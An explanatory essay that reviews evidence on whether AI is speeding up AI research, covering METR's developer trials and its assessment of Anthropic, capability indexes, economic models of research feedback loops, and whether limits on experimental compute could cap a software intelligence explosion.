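In the best-known experiment on working time, experienced developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI. METR ran the experiment in early 2025 with 16 developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

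That result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. The developers also knew their projects so well that AI could help them less than it would have helped a newcomer. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more relevant today, since much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. The raw results suggested a time saving of 18 percent for developers who had taken part in the first experiment and 4 percent for new recruits, but both margins of error included no saving. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. AI probably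 helped these developers most, so the experiment probably underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers had several agents running at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

In 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. A survey can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but it can't correct for the kind of misjudgement found in the 2025 trial.

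Surveys of AI companies' own staff have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its employees felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be just as well off if its technical employees had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. He called a speed-up that large very unlikely. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing.

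By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. The figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

### Research

Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, interpret the results and decide when to give up. In the summer 2026 experiment that Salvaggio cites, AI agents could do the engineering but were bad at giving up. The questions were based on unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers during training.

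This weakness matters less when a person supervises the agents and can stop a hopeless project after a day. Agents that struggle with open-ended research can therefore still speed up the work of human researchers. They would be much less useful without supervision, because a bad idea could use up weeks of experimental compute, the computing used to test research ideas.

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Anyone can check these records, unlike figures from inside a company. But the number of security flaws people find depends partly on how hard they look, and a new theorem may be of no use to AI research. The records on algorithms are the most relevant to self-improvement.

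Another METR project, published in April, separated the human contributions from the AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest measures algorithmic efficiency fairly directly, but a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. AI companies also keep their most valuable discoveries secret, so a public record could miss an acceleration already under way there.

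### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the models themselves comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic, putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied the company's records on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, but the team did not try those models.

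According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main publishable evidence was an index of model capability. Because any single benchmark has a maximum score, Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It places easy and hard benchmarks on that scale by comparing the scores of models that took both. METR used Anthropic's version, AECI. In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress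 would have taken about two years.

The interval understates the uncertainty. It accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how to build the scale, both of which greatly affect the result.

The biggest effect comes from how the scale treats difficulty. Suppose one model scores 50 percent on a test, the next 73 percent and the one after that 88 percent. The gain shrinks from 23 percentage points to 15. But under the kind of S-shaped curve such indexes commonly use, the two steps are equal, because the last questions on a test are harder to get right. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks. Under other assumptions about this spacing, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

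The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, because they continue the faster trend. METR dated each of them by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it.

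A jump and a lasting acceleration could both have happened. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fitted a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This analysis is informal, but it shows that the same data are compatible with a smaller lasting acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate. Alternatively, it suggested, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic also seems to have progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look larger.

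| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times as fast |
| Anthropic's estimate before METR added recent internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay's fit, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |

All of these figures are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but they don't establish a doubling. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR's team found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but readers still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

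METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported. It had become less confident of this because the models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section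 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI research assistants. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in April 2024, when the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster. AI could do much less of the work in a laboratory then. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. People can therefore nearly double the pace of progress by finding a better way to train models, and another such discovery could explain some of Anthropic's acceleration.

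METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Dividing a doubling this way gives about the same figure, since

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

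This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November 2026.

The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another. One thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted.

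Experimental compute is a separate matter. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments. He uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI. If AI multiplies labour by four and compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times, as fast. If the company also buys four times as much experimental compute, progress becomes four times as fast, and the extra chips account for almost half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50 percent once the growth in experimental compute is taken into account.

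Even if AI caused the extra spending by making the experiments more worthwhile, an acceleration that relies on buying chips is not self-sustaining, because a company can't keep buying them at an ever faster rate. The argument also needs figures that outsiders don't have on how much Anthropic's experimental compute has grown beyond its old trend.

The same kind of model helps to explain how researchers could feel 12 times faster while the models improve only twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

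1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace for the total to double. Where the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to triple. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's findings, Cotra assumes that it has become two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms come from labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute hasn't changed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
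3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates, researchers might need to be about 10 times as fast.

Her result is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. If experimental compute had also doubled relative to its old trend, a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms would require only 2.5² / 2, or about 3 times as much labour, instead of 6. The polls may also be badly wrong, as the developers' estimates were in 2025. Even so, the calculation shows why models improving twice as fast would imply a much larger increase in how much work researchers get done.

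AI is speeding up the building of AI mostly by helping people. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, the analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted, and the strength of the feedback loop depends on more than the size of the speed-up so far.

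### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and greater organisational investment.

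One of the laboratory's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different in an interview published a few weeks later, on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His remark is weaker evidence than the October report, which at least rested on a measured trend.

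Both statements may be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory would slow down without AI, so AI could be contributing a great deal just by keeping the pace steady. METR's comparison with Anthropic's past pace could therefore underestimate AI's contribution, because the company might have slowed down without it.

OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff has risen a hundredfold, which means it started at 1 percent or less. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments or training, so the rise is good evidence that the company finds the models useful. But it doesn't measure how much OpenAI gains from using them, and a company can overestimate the benefit of a tool, as the developers in METR's trial did.

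### Why the companies' evidence differs

Anthropic and Google DeepMind may really be moving at different speeds. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quotes a DeepMind employee as saying that Google did not prioritize agentic coding while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT. A company that started using coding agents later would also see their effects on its models later, because the agents have to improve its experiments before they can improve its models.

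Larger models are another possible explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing for it than the earlier trend predicted, since it belongs to a new tier of larger models. If so, the jump might be temporary. METR's later evidence counts against this as the main explanation, because the unreleased models kept up the faster pace and METR found no faster growth in training compute to account for it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, gives computing as part of the explanation for Gemini 4 Argon.

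The same analysis raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for the benchmarks in its internal index, which would make the index rise faster than the models' usefulness. METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes its models less than other companies do would make this less likely, but there isn't enough published evidence to tell which is right. Benchmarks are also becoming less informative at the top of the range, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models.

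The two companies' indexes are also not directly comparable, because each company chooses its own tests and scale. Under the least favourable assumption METR tried, Anthropic's progress had sped up by only 10 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from the steady rise at Google DeepMind. Finding out how much of the difference is real would require putting both companies' models, including the unreleased ones, on the same scale.

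The companies also have incentives to report some answers rather than others. Anthropic published its figures on code only days after filing to sell shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress was especially valuable to it. But it also had a reason to keep its estimate below two, because its own safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Google DeepMind had less to gain in October from saying that AI was transforming its research if competitors were ahead in coding agents. In November, it had more to gain from explaining why its newest models had improved. These incentives don't show that either company misreported anything, but they are a reason to give more weight to outside assessments such as METR's. However, METR depends on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising their redactions could reduce that access in future.

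## When does improvement feed on itself, and when does it fade?

Improvement feeds on itself when each advance in AI adds more research effort than the next one requires. If it adds less, progress slows again unless the company keeps adding people and chips. Figures published in September 2026 put the feedback loop at about 60 percent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Later evidence suggests the loop has become stronger, but doesn't show that it has crossed that threshold.

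### Jones's model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces technology, and several recent models of AI feedback loops start from it. Applied to AI, the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves is proportional to

L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is research labour and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing needed for a given level of capability halves. Researchers have to estimate lambda (λ) and beta (β) from data.

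Lambda (λ) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them test the same ideas and all of them spend time coordinating.

Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, a team that doubles efficiency in its first year needs two years for the second doubling and four for the third.

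In Jones's model β is greater than 0, so a team of fixed size always slows down in percentage terms. A laboratory has to keep adding researchers to maintain a steady pace. Jones thought population growth had supplied the extra researchers for the economy as a whole. AI companies have hired them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

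### When AI supplies the labour

A laboratory can't triple its staff every year forever, but it might use AI instead. Ord sets out the extreme case, in which AI does all of the research, as well as people do, and the number of chips stays the same. If better algorithms halve the computing that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour then grows in proportion to A, and the rate of improvement becomes proportional to

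A^λ × A^(1 − β) = A^(1 + λ − β)

Doubling efficiency now multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because easy ideas are scarcer. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

The AI researchers in this calculation increase in number but not in intelligence, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. A real laboratory could also use them to design more intelligent models, which makes the calculation something of a lower bound.

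The exponent 1 + λ − β makes a very large difference. In each row of this table, the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

| Exponent on A | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32 percent longer | 9.4 years | 47 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 19 percent shorter | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |

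If p is the exponent, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. For an exponent of 0.6, this is 2^0.4, or 1.32. For 1.3 it is 2^(−0.3), or 0.812, and the total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

1 + 0.812 + 0.812² + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 5.3 years

With an exponent of 1.3, efficiency in the model reaches infinity after about 5.3 years. A real laboratory would hit some limit before then, but the early part of the curve could still describe its progress well. The tenth doubling would take about eight weeks, compared with 12 years if the exponent were 0.6.

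A loop can also produce a lot of progress before it fades. Suppose the exponent is 0.6, but replacing people with AI makes research eight times as fast at the start. The first doubling then takes six and a half weeks instead of a year. Each later doubling still takes 32 percent longer than the last, but the laboratory completes seven of them, a 128-fold gain, in about two years and four months. The eighth would still take less than a year. Davidson (2026) likewise says in *Updates from METR report* that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the progress then failed to accelerate.

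### How fast ideas get harder to find

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth had earlier written an influential report on this question, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. They used a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient.

The threshold for r is the same as in the Jones model. For efficiency to keep growing steadily, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Each time research labour doubles, L^λ grows by a factor of 2^λ, so A can grow by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings. In steady growth, total past research doubles whenever current research does. Therefore

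r = λ / β

and r is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also when the exponent on A is greater than 1. The two numbers are otherwise different. If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, the exponent is 1.3 and r is about 1.4. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is still 1.3 but r is 2. Confusingly, Ord uses the letter r for the exponent.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI can do the research, this finding supports the case for an intelligence explosion, though sceptics often cite it as evidence against one. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period studied, while the research effort needed to maintain that pace doubled only about four times, which makes r about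 5. The paper's figures for the whole US economy imply an r of about a third.

Software seems to lie between these two. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Estimates for some other software, such as image recognition, were above 1, though with wide margins of error. Eth and Davidson concluded that r could well be above 1 for AI software. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They expected significant extra acceleration, though less than in the most extreme scenarios, and acknowledged that guesswork strongly influenced the result.

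That range is too wide to show whether growth would speed up or fade. The historical estimates also share a weakness, because researchers usually got more computing power for their experiments as their numbers grew. If AI supplies far more labour without more chips, the return on that labour could be lower than in the past.

### The September estimate

Cunningham and colleagues study the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three elasticities, and the loop can sustain an acceleration by itself only if the result is greater than 1:

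(return to research) × (capability response) × (research response) > 1

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency for each one percent rise in research effort, assuming steady growth. This is the same as r, except that research effort now includes people, AI and experimental compute. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the amount of available compute, which gives an estimated return of about 1.

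The capability response is how much models improve when their algorithms do. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the response at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and raising the score by one point takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency.

The research response is how much more research effort a laboratory gets from models that score one point higher. Almost no direct evidence exists on this, so the authors worked out how large it would have to be. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, the threshold is

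1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percent more research effort for each index point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

This threshold exists because a one-point gain also makes further improvements harder to find. The gain requires algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, and with a return of 1, continuing to improve them at the same percentage rate then takes about 15 percent more effort. If the better model supplies all of that extra effort, the pace holds steady without new staff or chips, and if it supplies more, the pace increases.

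To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers said that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, this comes to

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 percent per point. The improved models therefore supplied about 9 of the 15 percent needed, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.6.

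This 0.6 is not the exponent of 0.6 in the earlier table. The two are related by

exponent = 1 − β × (1 − loop strength)

so they cross 1 together, but a loop strength of 0.6 gives an exponent of 0.8 if β is 0.5. They are equal only if β happens to be 1.

The 9 percent could be too high or too low. The fourfold speed-up is probably too high, and it describes only people's work, which is one part of research effort. On the other hand, the calculation spreads the gain evenly from early 2025 onwards, although the most recent points were probably worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the research response to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

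The return to research may matter even more. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the formula's result varies greatly with the estimate used. This table holds growth in research effort at threefold a year and the research response at 9 percent.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Loop strength |
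|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 percent | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15 percent | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 percent | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent | 1.2 |

The tenfold estimate is the most recent of these and covers the whole process of developing a model. If it is right, the loop may already be above the threshold. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would lower the return. One sign of this is that OpenAI has increased the computing it uses to run coding models for its staff a hundredfold.

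Another estimate of the research response doesn't rely on how productive engineers feel. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the value of more capable AI workers by the share of research spending that goes on running them. Earlier studies imply that one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the previous model. Even at 30 percent, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before one more point added 15 percent to its research effort. Companies don't publish that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. This method also suggests that the loop was below the threshold, although the studies behind it are several years old.

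All these calculations leave out revenue. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in a longer version of their condition, but don't yet have the data to calibrate it. If the revenue loop is strong enough, AI progress could accelerate even if the research loop alone were too weak to cause this.

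### Cotra's reading of the METR result

In November 2026, Cotra drew a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. She derived a tenfold speed-up of researchers from it, which she compares to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside. She thinks Anthropic could not have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people. In her subtitle, she adds that, if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

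Her calculation first infers from a doubled pace of progress that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. This step is sound if training compute kept to its old trend, but the result depends on how much of the doubling is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. If algorithms and training compute contributed equally in the past, that speed-up requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast.

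Squaring the result, as Cotra does, gives four to nine times as much labour. The exponent of 0.55 that Tadepalli uses gives labour a slightly larger role and lowers the range to 3.5 to 7.4. Extra chips for experiments would lower it further.

The last adjustment, to about ten times, allows for the easy ideas that faster progress has used up. The September figures imply a much bigger adjustment. Suppose efficiency normally triples every year, but improves 2.5 times as fast for six months. It ends up 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. With a return to research of 1 and no duplicated effort, staying at the new pace then takes a further 2.3-fold increase in research effort. If experimental compute is still on its old path, labour has to supply the whole increase and rise by the square of that factor, or 5.2 times. The initial speed-up already required about six times as much labour,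 so the total increase in labour is more than 30 times.

Even the informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave only 12. So ideas may be getting harder to find more slowly than the September figures imply, or extra chips and staff may have contributed to the faster pace. The index may also exaggerate how much the models have improved. Davidson similarly argues that anyone who accepts the faster pace must raise their estimate of some part of the loop, unless hiring or experimental compute also sped up. If the explanation is that ideas are easier to find, the return to research is above 1 and the loop is closer to the threshold than Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

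### Does the acceleration compound?

Cotra's estimate of researcher speed is plausible but very uncertain. Predicting superintelligence within a year also requires assuming that faster research will keep producing models that speed up research even more.

A simple version of this extrapolation shows how much depends on the rate of compounding. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one year, and that the pace doubles after each further two years' worth. The next two years' worth takes 12 months, the following two take 6, then 3, and so on, so the whole series takes two years. To end within one year, the pace would have to double after each year's worth instead. Superintelligence might also arrive within a year if it needs only about two more years' worth of progress at the old pace, but nobody has a reliable measure of how far away it is.

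METR's result compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average since then, so it can't show which rate is right, or whether the acceleration compounds at all. A single step up to a new, constant pace would produce the same doubling. To detect compounding, METR would have to find that the pace was still rising during the past year, and the scores of a few models are too noisy to show this convincingly.

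A loop below the threshold can also speed up progress, as long as outside inputs keep growing. If its strength is 0.6, each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, which leads to another, so the total effect is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

Algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without the loop, and then stay at that pace. With the September figures, and again ignoring duplicated effort, algorithmic progress would be 1.7 times as fast one year after the loop began and 2.1 times as fast after two years.

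This explains a good part of what METR found, though probably not all of it, without assuming an explosion. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally, a 1.7-fold speed-up in algorithms makes the models improve only about 1.3 times as fast. Even the eventual 2.5-fold speed-up would make them improve only 1.75 times as fast. But Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace within about a year. So either the loop is now stronger than 0.6, or other causes, such as extra experimental compute, contributed more than METR believes.

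### What separates the two readings

The two analyses address partly different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. Cotra asks where progress is heading while companies continue to add both. Even if the loop could not keep accelerating progress with a fixed supply, it could still lead to very capable AI soon if companies add enough chips.

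They also cover different periods. Cunningham and colleagues average the benefit of AI since February 2025, while Cotra relies on results up to October 2026, including those of unreleased models. If AI has recently become much more useful for research, an average over the whole period would understate its current benefit.

The staff surveys offer a rough check on the recent period. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in the spring and a twelvefold one in October, so their apparent productivity tripled in about six months. Under Cotra's assumption that labour counts for half of research effort, one index point has to raise labour by about 32 percent to raise research effort by 15 percent. At that rate, labour would triple in about four points. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by nearly a point a month or more, so six months would bring at least five points.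 This puts the recent strength of the loop at no more than about 0.7. The surveys are too informal to support a firm conclusion, but even if they are accurate, they would put the loop above 1 only if the return to research were also higher than the September estimate.

The remaining disagreement is about the future. Cotra's extrapolation assumes that the benefits of AI will keep growing as they have in the past year, and that nothing else in the laboratory will start to hold research back. Davidson is less confident of this. Since METR's report, he has come to think that better models add much more research labour than he had believed, and that this labour is slightly better at producing progress without extra chips. He also thinks a given amount of research effort improves the models a bit more than he had expected. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but writes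 that "it could still go either way".

He also raises a doubt about algorithms that help only in very large training runs. If past gains depended on such algorithms, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would find fewer improvements than history suggests. He concludes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the effect is real but probably small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

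Lifland and colleagues are more confident that the acceleration will continue. They all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. In August, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz also reports an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and AI research is nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

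Full automation would greatly increase the research response, because AI could take over the work that still requires people. But the forecasts are mainly about when AI will be able to do the research, and the Jones model shows that growth can fade even when AI does all of it. Anthropic could provide much better evidence by publishing how much research effort each new model adds and how fast its staff and experimental compute are growing. If Anthropic's pace rises again over the next year while staff and compute grow no faster than before, the acceleration will be much harder to explain as a single jump.

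## What could hold the loop back?

The most serious constraint on the loop is probably a shortage of chips for experiments, which a laboratory could face long before it runs short of AI researchers. The evidence doesn't show that this shortage would stop an acceleration early on, but it could well end one later. Other constraints could slow the loop or limit it to certain kinds of progress.

### Experimental compute

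AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which takes chips. Suppose a laboratory suddenly has ten times as many researchers, all of them AI systems, but no more chips for experiments. If they can make up for this by choosing their experiments more carefully, economists call labour and compute substitutes. If every idea needs its own experiment, however clever the researchers are, the two inputs are complements, and most of the researchers will be waiting for a free chip.

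The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In the formula that economists usually use, with labour L and compute K equally important at the start, the pace of progress is

(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

This table shows what happens if K stays at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K.

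| Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | Pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |

Ten times as many researchers would help in every row. The rows differ much more in how far the acceleration could go. Researchers at Epoch AI used an elasticity of about 0.7, from a study of American factories, to argue that software alone could not sustain an explosion for long.

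Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They worked out what it would mean for a laboratory where AI can do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. In the notation of the Jones model, λ is the return to adding researchers and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress then explodes only if

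- λ > β, when σ is above 1
- (1 − γ) × λ > β, when σ is exactly 1 and γ is compute's share of research effort
- β < 0, when σ is below 1

The last condition means that ideas would have to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute would not be a hard limit. But the companies were also training ever larger models, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model. When they counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable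 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

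Even an elasticity of exactly 1 would make an explosion much harder. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share of research effort at about two-thirds. An explosion would then require a return to research, r = λ/β, above 3 instead of above 1. The paper's figures on OpenAI's growth imply an r of about 1.

Tom Davidson gives several replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The most important is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow together, so the condition goes back to λ > β whatever the elasticity.

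This works only if experiments at a given level of capability remain informative. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as their biggest training run, better algorithms don't help, because they make the biggest run more efficient too. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so researchers can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. That is good evidence against a strict limit, but the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period, which could have hidden a weaker limit.

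He also points out that economists' estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in their field became as good as its best people.

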